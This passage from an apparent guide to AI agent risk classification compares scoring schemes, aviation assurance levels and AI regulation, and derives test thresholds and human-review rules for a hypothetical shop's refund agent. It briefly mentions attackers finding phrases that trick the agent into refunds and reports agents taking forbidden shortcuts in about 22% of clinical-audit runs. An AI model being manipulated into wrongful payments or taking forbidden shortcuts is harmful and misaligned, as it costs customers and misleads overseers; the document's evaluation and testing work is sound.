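| Persistence | 2 | 2 | 2 | Memory lasts for one conversation |
| Reversibility | 1 | 2 | 3 | A stranger who takes over an account in C may do lasting damage |
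| Control authority | 1 | 1 | 1 | It directs no other agents |
| Data sensitivity | 2 | 2 | 2 | Confidential customer records |
| Aggregation risk | 1 | 1 | 1 | It does not combine data across conversations |
| Data egress paths | 1 | 2 | 2 | Drafts go only to staff in A |
| **Average** | **1.25** | **1.92** | **2.08** | |
| **Class** | **Medium** | **High** | **High** | |

Settings B and C fall in the same class, although an agent in C can do far more harm. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 conversations a year and 1% end in a wrong refund. In setting B, those 100 refunds cost the shop at most $5,000. In setting C, they cost $40,000 if the average wrong refund is $400, not counting any stolen accounts. A rule that used only the average score would barely do better, because the average rises by just 9% from B to C. The rise is small because scores can't go above 3 and most of the twelve dimensions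 score the same in both settings.

Much of the problem comes from the blast radius score, which is 3 for any agent whose potential harm is "enterprise-wide or public-facing". This mixes the size of the harm with who is exposed to it. If the shop assigned someone to watch the conversations in setting B and step in, the autonomy score would fall to 2, but the class would still be high. Lowering the refund limit from $50 to $5 wouldn't change the class either. A team that looked only at the class would have no reason to make either improvement.

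Liu and colleagues don't apply the public-facing rule consistently. They give their typical transaction agent, which executes payments and approves claims, a 1 for both blast radius and action authority, but in the rubric those scores are for small-scale harm and for agents that only read or advise, respectively. They conclude that medium is arguably the lowest class for any customer-facing transaction agent, but under the rubric's wording such an agent should be high. They also list customer-service agents that resolve tickets independently under "autonomous agents", which they class as high. The shop could therefore put its agent in either class, depending on which example it copied. However, Liu and colleagues advise users to score the actual system rather than rely on its type.

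The result for setting A also depends on how customer names and addresses are scored. They score 2 as confidential data, but could score 3 as "regulated" data because privacy law covers them in many countries. A strict scorer would put all three settings in the high class, and the shop couldn't tell from the classes which setting needs the most testing. The table uses a 2, following Liu and colleagues' transaction example, which gives account histories the same score.

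### Scoring actions instead of agents

A team can get a finer classification by scoring each action separately. Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, do this with a score from 0 to 100. A language model or a person rates an action from 0 to 1 on several dimensions, such as privacy, consent and reversibility, and gives each dimension a weight. In the simplest case, where the action has only one context, the score is a weighted average:

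γ = 100 × (u₁s₁ + u₂s₂ + …) / (u₁ + u₂ + …)

where s is the rating on a dimension and u is its weight. With several contexts, such as an unfamiliar website and an unverified user, AURA first averages over the contexts within each dimension. In the sample thresholds, an action that scores below 30 is low-risk and goes ahead automatically, one between 30 and 60 triggers safeguards, and one above 60 goes to a person.

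Satta Chiris and Mishra's AURA gives a risk score of 58 to a web agent about to submit someone's personal details to an untrusted site. The agent pauses, confirms which email address to use and verifies the user before continuing. AURA can make such checks while an agent is running, and teams can also use it before deployment to find the actions that need the most attention.

AURA would let the shop score a small refund and a change of email address differently, but because it averages across dimensions, an action with one serious risk can still get a low score. Satta Chiris and Mishra suggest, as one possible weighting, 50% for universal dimensions, 40% for those specific to the field and 10% for those specific to the action. Suppose account takeover is the only dimension the shop treats as specific to changing an email address, and the shop rates it 1, the maximum, and every other dimension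 0.2. The score is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 100, or 28, which is low enough for the email change, the most dangerous action in setting C, to go ahead automatically.

Satta Chiris and Mishra provide a second measure that can detect this. They calculate how widely the ratings spread around their average and convert the result into a concentration score from 0 to 100. In the shop's example, the standard deviation is 0.24 and the concentration score is 48, a sign that one or two dimensions account for most of the risk. They recommend a targeted review when risk is concentrated, but the sample thresholds use only the average, so the shop would have to add a rule for concentration scores. Their paper has no data on whether AURA's scores predict harm, and TrustX ARC lacks such data for its own scores.

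A simpler version is already in use. In a case study in IMDA's framework, the automation company Dayos scored every type of internal IT ticket before its agent went live, based on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of tickets, including password resets, fell in the lowest tier, 30% in the middle one, and 10% in the top one. The top tier includes security changes, which Dayos doesn't let the agent handle. The case study shows that the method is workable, but it reports no error rates, so it doesn't show whether the tiers are right.

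Dayos's tiers would not transfer directly to the shop. A wrong password reset for an employee may be easy to correct, whereas a shop that resets a password for a stranger may hand over a customer's account. The shop can ask the same questions about its own agent's actions:

| Action | Settings | If the agent gets it wrong | Can the shop undo it? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a reply | A | Staff have to correct it | Yes, before sending | Low |
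| Send a reply | B, C | The customer may rely on a false promise | Only by correcting it later | Medium |
| Refund up to $50 | B, C | The shop loses up to $50 | Partly | Medium |
| Refund any amount | C | The shop may lose a large sum | Partly | High |
| Change an email address | C | A stranger may take over the account | Often too late | High |

If we classify each setting by its most dangerous action, A is low risk, B is medium and C is high. This is more useful for allocating tests than the TrustX result, because it separates B from C and identifies the two actions responsible. Dayos's question about human review also suggests a possible design change. Customers probably change their email addresses rarely enough for staff to approve every request, which would leave large refunds as the agent's only high-risk action.

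Scoring actions separately can miss harm that builds up. One wrong $50 refund is a nuisance, but an attacker who finds a phrase that gets the agent to issue one could use it a thousand times and take $50,000. Two actions can also do more harm together than separately, as when the agent changes an email address and then sends a gift card to the new one. The shop should therefore score repeated and combined actions as well, and setting B should stay in the medium class only if its software also limits total refunds per day. The TrustX rubric is a useful checklist because its dimensions include errors that carry forward and harm that accumulates.

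### Who assigns the class

The people who know an agent best often have a reason to score its risk low. In TrustX ARC, the high risk class can require outside validation, regulatory reporting and board approval, all of which delay a launch. One point on one dimension can decide the class, so in setting A a team with a deadline could avoid the high class without lying, by describing customer records as "confidential" rather than "regulated".

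Honest mistakes, by contrast, tend to raise an agent's risk class when the highest score decides it. Suppose an agent deserves no 3, but a scorer has a 5% chance of wrongly giving one on each of the twelve dimensions. If the mistakes are independent, the agent has a 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%, chance of getting at least one 3 and ending up in the high class. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that different users may reach different results, and try to reduce this with detailed guidance. Having two people score separately and discuss each disagreement would help with both problems.

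The Forum assigns classification to the organisation that deploys the agent, since it knows the workflow and the data, while developers supply the technical details. Both the person responsible for the deployment and a separate person responsible for its risk must approve the result. In another of IMDA's case studies, the accounting firm PwC Singapore divides the work similarly for an agent that drafts reports. The owner of the use case confirms that it is appropriate, and a technology risk team supports the assessment and advises on controls.

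A small shop has no risk team, but the person who would have to recover bad refunds and answer angry customers can score the risk. They may score it too high, since they would have to deal with a failure and gain little from the launch, but their bias at least offsets the product team's. Written reasons make either bias easier to spot, especially when they replace a vague claim like "refund risk is limited" with one a colleague can check in a few minutes, such as "the payment account rejects refunds above $50".

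If the shop buys the agent from a vendor, the vendor has an incentive to make the sale and may be the only one who knows what the agent remembers or where it sends data. IMDA still holds the deploying organisation accountable, and advises it to demand disclosures about the agent's capabilities and data handling. If the vendor won't answer, the shop should assume the worse score or deny the agent access to the data in question.

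### When to classify again

A risk class describes a deployment only as it stood when it was classified, so the team should record which changes would make the class invalid. The Forum's playbook calls for a statement of the conditions that would put the agent outside its intended use. For setting B, these might include a higher refund limit, access to account details or use by a second shop. Without such a list, an agent can move from B to C through small changes that nobody treats as a new deployment.

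Liu and colleagues recommend a new assessment when an agent's capabilities, tools or deployment context change. Under their rules, even a small feature can raise an agent's class. If the shop let the agent in setting A remember customers between conversations, its persistence score would rise from 2 to 3, and its class from medium to high. The much larger step from B to C would leave the class at high, so the shop should compare the individual scores as well.

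The changes that require retesting an agent are often different from those that require reclassifying it. A new language model makes old test results unreliable, but if the agent keeps the same data and permissions, the harm it could do, and therefore its class, usually stays the same. A new permission can raise the class even if the model and its success rate stay the same.

An employee may build an agent for personal use and share it with colleagues until a whole department depends on it, even though nobody decided to deploy it. The Forum recommends bringing such an agent into the formal process once it connects to company systems, works across teams or takes actions with significant consequences.

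A deployment can also change without any decision by the organisation that runs it. If customers start using their own AI assistants to claim refunds, the shop's agent will be dealing with software that the shop doesn't control and that can make thousands of requests. The Forum places interactions between agents from different organisations and platforms at the highest of its three deployment levels, because no central authority governs both sides. The shop would miss this change if it reviewed the deployment only after making changes of its own, so it should also regularly check who is using the agent and for what.

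## From risk class to required tests and thresholds

After putting setting C in the high-risk class, the shop still needs to know how many stolen accounts are too many and how hard testers should try to steal one. Each class therefore needs its own tests and thresholds. Aviation has done this for software for decades, and its scheme is far more specific than current AI rules.

### Levels for aviation software

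Developers of commercial aircraft software usually get it approved by following the standard DO-178C. A separate safety assessment first identifies the worst effect a software failure could have on the aircraft. That effect sets the software's level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety.

The level determines how many objectives the developers must meet. An objective is a result, such as "Source Code complies with low-level requirements". *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) contrasts standards that set objectives with prescriptive ones, which mandate particular methods.

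The failure rates and numbers of objectives in the table below come from Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools for this software. The code coverage for levels B and C comes from *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the US aviation regulator, and the coverage for level A comes from Verifysoft's *DO-178C Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*.

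| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Permitted failure rate per flight hour | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check | Code coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | 71 | 33 | Conditions |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 69 | 21 | Decisions |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 62 | 8 | Statements |
| D | Minor | 1 in 100,000 or more | 26 | 5 | None |
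| E | No effect on safety | No limit | 0 | 0 | None |

Code coverage measures how much of the code the tests exercise. Suppose ordinary software decided the shop's refunds with a line of code that grants a refund if the order is under 30 days old and the item is unopened.

- Level C requires statement coverage, so the tests must run every statement. One request that leads to a refund is enough for this line.
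- Level B adds decision coverage, so the tests must include a request that the code pays and one that it refuses.
- Level A adds "modified condition/decision coverage", so the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. This takes three requests: a recent order with an unopened item, an old order with an unopened item, and a recent order with an opened item.

If the programmer had forgotten to check for opened items, the software could pass the tests for levels C and B, but the third request at level A would expose the mistake.

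Code coverage is a poor measure for a language model, because a single refund request probably runs nearly all the code that computes an answer. The model's behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers, which contain no "if" statements for a tester to cover. But the shop can apply the same idea to its refund policy. If the policy has six conditions, testers can write one request that meets them all and six that each break exactly one. Testing every combination would take 64 requests instead of seven. Seven is a minimum, since testers should also reword and repeat each request. The software that enforces the $50 refund limit is ordinary code, so the shop can apply the aviation criteria to it directly.

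The number of objectives more than doubles from level D to level C, where developers have to verify the detailed design as well as the behaviour of the finished software. Level A has only two more objectives than level B, but it requires independent checks for twelve more. Similarly, moving an agent to a higher class could change who tests it as well as what they test. Some objectives, including those for tracking versions, stay the same from level D to level A. The shop should track versions in all three settings, because a test result is of little use if nobody knows which model and prompts produced it.

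No team can test software for a billion flight hours, which is about 114,000 years. The permitted failure rates apply to the aircraft's systems. Under DO-178C, developers must provide evidence that the software meets its requirements, but they don't have to measure its failure rate. Holloway, in *Making the Implicit Explicit*, finds that this approach rests on the unstated assumption that showing the software is correct is enough to show that it is safe, provided the safety assessment has produced the right requirements.

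Holloway considered the standard's record strong because nobody had attributed a fatal commercial accident to a software error. That was before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down after faulty readings from a single sensor. The main problem was what Boeing had designed the software to do, so more tests against the same requirements might not have revealed it. An agent can fail in the same way. If a shop's policy lets anyone who knows an order number change the account's email address, an agent that follows the policy will let strangers take over customers' accounts.

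Holloway and Graydon also looked for reasons why each level's objectives are sufficient, and in most cases found none in the standard or its supporting documents. Confidence in the scheme therefore rests largely on decades of experience, and AI agents have no such track record. The shop can borrow the structure, but it has no comparable evidence that any given list of tests is enough.

IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, links classes to numbers more directly. It gives each of its four safety integrity levels a range of permitted failure rates, which becomes ten times stricter with each higher level.

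### What AI rules leave open

AI rules rarely set numerical thresholds. The EU AI Act reserves its most detailed testing duties for high-risk systems. *Article 9*, in the European Commission's online guide to the Act, requires providers to test these systems before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" and to reduce the remaining risk until it "is judged to be acceptable". The article contains no thresholds and does not define "acceptable".

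The European Commission's *Article 15* requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and providers must declare their accuracy figures in the instructions for use. These duties make it harder for a provider to run the tests first and then pick a threshold its system meets, but they don't stop it from picking a low one in advance. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance checklist from a German research institute, includes a yes/no check on whether a system "has documented its accuracy, error rates and limits", which a system with a documented accuracy of 60% would pass as easily as one with 99%.

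Technical standards may eventually narrow the choice, but they are late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, cites the delay as one reason compliance has been harder than expected. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in listed sensitive areas, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery and medical devices.

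The shop's agent is probably not high-risk under the Act in any of its settings. The Bundesnetzagentur's *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from Germany's network regulator, lists eight sensitive areas, including employment, law enforcement and access to essential services. Retail refunds are not among them. The European Commission's *Essential Services* does list systems that decide eligibility for public assistance. An agent that approved $50 welfare payments could therefore be high-risk, while one that could give away any customer's account at the shop would not be. The legal class depends mainly on the system's purpose, so the shop still needs its own classification to separate setting B from setting C. Other parts of the Act can apply to the agent, including transparency rules, in force since August 2026, that require people to be told they are dealing with an AI system.

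American banks have even less guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), issued with two other regulators in April 2026, excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks must therefore use their existing risk practices to work out suitable controls for agents. *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI*, published by the consultancy CRA, reported in July 2026 that the regulators were planning to request information on such systems.

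For the statistical models it does cover, the guidance matches the rigour of testing to a model's "materiality", which depends on the model's purpose and how much the bank's decisions rely on it. A bank may need only to list and monitor an immaterial model, while a material one calls for more thorough testing. Banks set their own performance thresholds, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance.

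Rules for governments' own use of AI follow a similar pattern. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making sorts federal systems into four impact levels and requires more review and human involvement at higher levels. In the US, a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it. Neither document sets a general maximum error rate.

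Voluntary schemes also lack thresholds for release. In TrustX ARC, Liu and colleagues link each risk class to controls, such as documentation and audit logs for low risk, and limits on behaviour and a kill switch for medium risk. A shop that followed these recommendations would know that its agent needed an audit log, but not how many logged errors should stop the release.

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an American group that develops guidance for AI in healthcare, comes closest to providing numerical thresholds. CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* lists metrics for agents alongside results from published studies, but it calls these results "reference points" and tells organisations to set thresholds against a local baseline. For many of the metrics, such as the share of a workflow that an agent completes correctly without help, it reports that the literature contains no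 universal threshold.

CHAI is right not to turn these results into pass marks. In one benchmark on its list, the best model completed 46% of long tasks involving patient records. No hospital should conclude that 46% is good enough, because the figure only describes what models could do at the time. The AI Act has the same problem because Recital 74 of its preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, ties the appropriate level of accuracy both to a system's purpose and to the "generally acknowledged state of the art". When the state of the art falls short of what the purpose demands, a provider should not release the system for that purpose.

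Thresholds can also circulate without evidence. CHAI mentions thresholds of 5% and 8% for the share of callers who hang up before an agent has helped them, but warns that the study cited for these thresholds contains neither figure. Teams should check the source of any threshold they borrow.

AI rules, then, mostly specify risk classes and properties and leave someone else to set the thresholds, though not always the deployer. The AI Act assigns this to the provider, which is usually the company that develops the system. If the shop bought its agent from a vendor that declared 97% accuracy, the shop would still have to decide whether a 3% error rate was acceptable.

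Some of this freedom is reasonable, since a wrong refund and a wrong diagnosis shouldn't have the same threshold. But aviation regulators deal with equally varied software, and they set a tolerable failure rate for each severity of harm. AI regulators could do the same for failures in particular uses, such as wrongful refusals of welfare payments. Until they do, most teams will have to derive their own thresholds.

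### Deriving a threshold from tolerable harm

A team can start from the amount of harm it would tolerate in a year and divide by the number of occasions on which that harm could occur:

permitted rate = tolerable failures per year / occasions per year

Suppose setting C handles 200,000 conversations a year and the shop would tolerate 20 serious wrongful actions in that time, meaning changes to the wrong person's account or wrong refunds of more than $500. The permitted rate is then 1 in 10,000 conversations. An agent that avoided serious wrongful actions in 99.9% of conversations would still take 200 a year, ten times the limit.

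Choosing the limit of 20 is harder than the arithmetic. Current practice is a sensible place to start. If staff handling the same conversations make 30 serious mistakes a year, a limit of 20 would be an improvement. CHAI lists a study that made this kind of comparison in emergency medicine, where AI-assisted triage was correct in 89.3% of 150 cases and traditional triage in 74.7% of another 150. A team needs to compare the kinds of errors as well as their number, because an agent that makes fewer mistakes overall could still make more of the dangerous ones. Its mistakes may also come all at once, and 20 errors in one afternoon from a faulty update are harder to handle than 30 made by different employees over a year.

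The shop could instead choose the limit by comparing the cost of errors with the money the agent saves. This works for wrong refunds, which the shop pays for itself, but works badly for stolen accounts, where the customer bears much of the harm. If each stolen account cost the shop $100 in compensation and the agent saved $200,000 a year, counting only the shop's costs could justify almost 2,000 stolen accounts a year. Few customers would agree to that, so the shop should set the limit for stolen accounts separately and much lower.

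Different harms need separate limits. The shop might divide its limit of 20 serious errors a year into 5 wrong account changes and 15 large wrong refunds. If only 4,000 conversations a year involve a request to change an email address, the permitted error rate for those is 5/4,000, or 1 in 800. The same five errors are 1 in 40,000 of all 200,000 conversations, but checking the 1 in 800 rate takes far fewer test conversations because the tester can test only email-change requests. This works only if the agent cannot change an address in any other conversation. The shop can ensure that with software that withholds the account tool until a customer has asked for a change and verified their identity.

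A second safeguard also loosens the threshold for the agent. If a safeguard stops a share s of the agent's errors before they do harm, the formula becomes

permitted rate = tolerable failures / (occasions × (1 − s))

Suppose the shop sends a confirmation link to the old email address before making any change, and this stops 90% of wrongful changes. The agent's permitted rate then rises from 1 in 800 to 1 in 80. But the 90% has to be measured on the kinds of failure that get past the agent. A thief who has broken into the customer's email can use it both to convince the agent and to click the link, so the safeguard would be weakest in some of the cases the agent fails to catch.

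A permitted failure rate is a poor threshold for deliberate attacks, because an attacker can repeat whatever works. If one in a thousand phrases works, the shop could lose one account or hundreds, depending on how quickly it notices. The shop should instead require that no attack in a fixed test set succeeds, and cap total daily refunds in case one gets through.

### When testing cannot show the threshold

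Showing with reasonable confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 test conversations without a serious error. At the $1.84 a run that Kapoor and colleagues paid on their benchmarks, they would cost about $55,000 for one version of the agent. If the shop can afford only 3,000 conversations, even a test with no serious errors would be compatible with about 200 a year after deployment.

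The shop could raise its tolerance to 200, but it would then be accepting more harm to avoid the expense of testing. Reducing the agent's authority would be better. Similarly, under Article 9, providers of high-risk systems should first remove or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then add controls for the risks that remain, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

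The shop can start with the tests it is able to run and work out how much authority they would justify giving the agent. Suppose staff take over all changes to account details, leaving wrong refunds as the main risk. Each year the agent handles 100,000 refund requests, and the shop would tolerate $20,000 of wrong refunds. If the agent could refund at most $50 per request, and every wrong refund were for the full $50 in the worst case, the shop could tolerate 400 wrong refunds, or 1 in 250 requests.

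| Refund limit | Wrong refunds tolerated per year | Permitted rate | Approximate test requests needed, with no wrong refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 400 | 1 in 250 | 750 |
| $200 | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| $1,000 | 20 | 1 in 5,000 | 15,000 |

With 3,000 test requests, the shop could justify a limit of $200. It might still choose $50, since most refunds may be small and the cheaper test would leave money for testing attacks and unusual requests. But if many customers are due refunds of $150, staff would have to handle all of those under the lower limit, and the shop could compare the cost of that work with the cost of 2,250 more test runs.

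A limit in software is also easier to check than the behaviour of a language model. Testing whether the model will respect a $50 limit requires many conversations in which customers plead, argue and lie. A programmer can test the payment software by requesting refunds of $50 and $50.01, trying to split a larger refund into several small ones, and reviewing the short piece of code that enforces the limit. The shop should therefore move as many requirements as it can from the model to ordinary code. It can't move all of them, because someone or something still has to judge whether a customer's parcel arrived damaged.

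### Must-pass metrics for the shop

The shop's most important must-pass metrics test the main safeguard in each setting: in A, whether staff notice bad drafts; in B, whether the refund limits work; and in C, whether the identity check keeps strangers out of customers' accounts.

The thresholds below are illustrative. They reuse the figures derived above where possible, and the rest are judgements that another organisation could reasonably make differently. A dash means the metric is not must-pass in that setting.

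| Dimension | Metric | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Staff time per reply, compared with writing it from scratch | Lower | – | – |
| Capability | Ordinary requests that end in the correct state | – | At least 95% | At least 98% |
| Reliability | Refund requests up to $50 that end in a wrong payment | – | At most 1 in 250 | At most 1 in 250 |
| Reliability | Conversations with a serious wrongful action | – | – | At most 1 in 10,000 |
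| Reliability | Simulated payment faults that lead to a double refund | – | 0 of 100 | 0 of 300 |
| Responsibility | Attempted actions beyond the agent's permissions that software blocks | All | All | All |
| Responsibility | Known attacks that obtain a forbidden refund or account change | – | 0 of 200 | 0 of 1,000, and none by outside experts |
| Responsibility | Gap in wrongly refused refunds between customer groups | – | At most 2 percentage points | At most 2 percentage points |
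| User experience | Planted faulty drafts that staff catch | At least 90% | – | – |
| User experience | Test customers who ask for a person and reach one | – | All | All |

User experience is the deciding test in setting A, but teams often neglect it. A review cited by CHAI found that 83% of studies of agents used technical metrics and only 30% used human-centred ones. A shop that copied common practice would measure the quality of the drafts and might never check whether staff still read them. It doesn't need a high threshold for the agent's own accuracy, provided staff catch the errors and still save time. In a study of hospital summaries on the same CHAI list, doctors changed 31.5% of the text in AI-written drafts, compared with 44.8% in drafts by other doctors.

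The thresholds for capability and wrong payments in setting B count different failures, so the first can allow the agent to fail 5% of requests while the second allows only 0.4%. An agent can meet both if it usually fails by refusing a refund or passing the customer to staff, and seldom by paying when it shouldn't. Wrong refusals cost the shop nothing at first but are unfair to customers, so every customer who asks for a person has to reach one. An average refusal rate could also hide worse treatment of one group, such as customers who write in a second language, so the shop has to measure the gap between groups.

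The table has no must-pass metrics for speed or running cost. A slow or expensive agent is a reason to delay release or choose another model, but the shop can weigh speed and cost against other results without putting customers at risk. This would change if delay itself could do harm. For example, CHAI lists an app that advises rescue workers on psychological first aid, which took 5 to 7 seconds to respond in real use. A maximum response time could reasonably be must-pass for a tool like this.

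The risk class should also affect who runs the tests. In setting A, the team that built the agent can test it. In setting B, a colleague who did not build it should at least choose the attacks and check the results. In setting C, it is worth paying outsiders to attack the agent, because whoever designed the identity check is likely to try the tricks it was designed to stop.

*AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, guidance from the EU's aviation regulator, EASA, describes DO-178C as a set of objectives, activities that can satisfy them, and evidence that they have been satisfied. The shop can write each must-pass metric in the same form. For wrong payments in setting B, the objective is a rate of at most 1 in 250, the activity is 750 simulated refund requests, and the evidence is the payment records. Writing this before the tests begin makes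 it obvious if someone later drops the hardest requests or loosens the limit to 1 in 200.

A longer list of must-pass tests is not always safer. If a good agent has a 5% chance of failing each of eight independent tests through bad luck, it has a 34% chance of failing at least one. A team that often sees good agents fail will be tempted to excuse failures, including real ones. The shop should therefore make a metric must-pass only if it would cancel the release over that result alone, and record the other metrics for comparison.

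If the agent misses a must-pass threshold, the shop can repair it and test again, or release it with less authority. Similarly, under SR 26-2, a bank that urgently needs a model before validation is finished can limit the model's use or monitor it more closely. An agent that fails the account-takeover test for setting C could still run in setting B if software blocks its access to account details and caps its refunds at $50, and if it meets every threshold for B.

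## Setting a reliability target and meeting it with human review

In setting B, the shop could have staff check some refunds before it pays them. A customer would then get the right refund if the agent was right or a staff member corrected its mistake. An agent that misses its threshold on its own might therefore still be fit for release if staff see enough of its mistakes and fix them.

On this view, the team should qualify the agent together with the people who check it, and should first decide how often the two together must get the work right. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) turn this into a procedure called READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment). They work at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, builds agents for businesses, and announced READY in September. In READY, "reliability" means the share of cases that end in success after any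 human review, which is closer to task success than to consistency across runs.

### From a target to a review rule

The team starts by defining success as a set of conditions that must all hold. For a refund, the conditions might be that the amount is correct, the agent verified the customer's identity, and it broke no rules. A correct refund to an unverified customer would then count as a failure. The team next runs the agent on representative cases and records whether it succeeded on each one, along with a signal that might predict success, such as the agent's stated confidence.

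The team then compares rules for deciding which cases people review. A simple rule is to review every case in which the agent's stated confidence falls below a cut-off. A higher cut-off usually catches more errors but takes more staff time, so the team looks for the cheapest rule that meets the target:

choose π from Π to minimise C(π), subject to R(π) ≥ Y and ρ(L) ≤ B

- π is a review rule, and Π is the set of rules the team is comparing.
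- C(π) is the average cost per case, including the agent's running cost and the reviewers' time.
- R(π) is the probability that a case ends in success under the rule.
- Y is the reliability target.
- L is the loss from a case under the rule, such as money paid out wrongly, ρ turns the losses across all cases into one measure of risk, and B is the most risk the organisation will accept.

The limit on risk is optional. It matters when failures differ in severity, because a $5 mistake and a stolen account each count as one failure in R. The risk measure ρ could be the probability of a severe event or the average loss in the worst 1% of cases. With the first measure, B would be the shop's limit in setting C of 1 serious wrongful action in 10,000 conversations. If none of the rules considered meets every condition, the agent isn't ready for that target under any of them.

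With a confidence cut-off, R is a weighted average:

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share of cases the agent handles without review, a is its success rate on those cases, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end correctly. If every review costs the same, the cheapest rule is the one that reviews the fewest cases. People review the work only after the agent has finished, so the team can try every cut-off on the same saved runs. A new target or a change in reviewers' pay needs only a new calculation.

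Finally, the team freezes the chosen rule and tests it on cases that weren't used to choose it. The rule qualifies only if the lower end of the statistical margin of error reaches the target. This guards against a cut-off that looked good by luck. In their study, Chatrath and colleagues also aimed five percentage points above each target when they chose a rule. Of the rules chosen this way, 95% passed the final test, compared with 46% of those chosen without the extra five points.

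Suppose the shop's agent gets 80 of 100 refund requests right, and staff review the 30 it was least confident about, which include 15 of its 20 errors. If staff correct all 15, then 95 requests end correctly. If they correct only four in five of the errors they see, they fix 12 and the total is 92. In the formula, h is then 90%, because 27 of the 30 reviewed requests end correctly. If staff also wrongly change two decisions that were already right, the total drops to 90.

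If the shop had picked 30 requests at random, it could have expected to find only six errors, and even perfect reviewers would have raised the total only to 86. Finding 15 errors that way would take about 75 reviews, which at $4 each would cost $300 instead of $120.

### The clinical-audit study

Chatrath and colleagues tried the method on 16 agent systems and 750 cases, using half of the cases to choose a cut-off for each system and the other half to test it. The cases come from *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) and are built from the anonymised records of real hospital patients. In one type of case, the agent has to work out whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It answers yes, no, too little data or medically ambiguous, and states its confidence as a percentage.

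The table shows seven of the systems at a target of 76%. The first two columns of results come from the cases used to choose the cut-off, and the last two from the unseen cases. The final column assumes that reviewers get 90% of their cases right.

| System | Accuracy without review | Accuracy on the half of cases it was most confident about | Cases sent to review | Estimated reliability with review |
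|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 83.7% | 29.6% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 79.2% | 39.2% | 82.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 83.1% | 22.4% | 83.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 82.8% | 10.9% | 76.2% (did not qualify) |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 66.4% | 79.8% | 61.9% | 87.4% |
| MiniMax M3 | 66.4% | 79.8% | 33.9% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 74.5% | 100% | 90.0% |

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more review. Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its successes from its errors, so the hospital could leave more of its cases unreviewed. The confidence percentages don't have to be accurate as probabilities, as long as higher ones go with more successes. Across the 16 systems, accuracy was almost unrelated to how well confidence separated successes from errors (a correlation of −0.12).

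A team can therefore record the agent's confidence in every run of its first capability test, which takes almost no extra work, and check whether confidence is lower in the runs the agent gets wrong. If it isn't, the agent may be expensive to supervise even if its accuracy is good.

The exact review figures deserve less trust. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, which left few possible cut-offs, and it could meet the target only by sending every case to a person. Qwen's confidence was a better guide overall than MiniMax's, but Qwen needed far more review because its nearest usable cut-off overshot the target by 11 points. GLM-5.2 needed very little review, but its result was too close to the target to pass the statistical test.

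Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 tie only on the cases used to choose the cut-offs. On the unseen cases, the paper's results for each type of verdict imply that Sonnet 5 was correct on about 75% and GPT-5.4 on about 69%. The principle still holds, but a buyer shouldn't expect the same ten-point difference in human review on other cases.

The headline results also count any run with a correct verdict as a success. Chatrath and colleagues repeated the analysis with the added condition that the agent took no forbidden shortcut, such as treating the time a doctor ordered a scan as the time the scan took place. About 22% of runs contained such a shortcut. The share of cases needing human review rose to 41.6% for Sonnet 5 and 46.9% for GPT-5.4, and two more Gemini systems had to send every case to a person. A team that leaves a condition out of its definition of success will underestimate how much review it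 needs.

A review rule can use more than stated confidence. Chatrath and colleagues also tested a rule that sent every "too little data" or "medically ambiguous" verdict to review, along with low-confidence yes and no verdicts. Across all systems and targets, it required slightly less review on average than using confidence alone (48.9% of cases against 53.0%), although they had expected it to waste reviewers' time. The shop could likewise test a rule that sends staff every claim about a damaged parcel, to see whether it requires less review than relying on confidence alone.

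### How many errors reviewers catch

The 90% success rate for reviewers is an assumption, since nobody in this study reviewed the cases that the agents sent to them. The results depend heavily on it. With perfect reviewers, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 would need almost the same amount of review, 25.6% and 27.2% of cases. With reviewers who are right 80% of the time, they would need 41.6% and 68.8%, and nine of the 16 systems would have to send every case to a person.

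Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge this and say that future studies should measure reviewers directly. They also calculate how good reviewers must be for each chosen rule to qualify, which is 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4. A hospital can compare its own staff with these figures.

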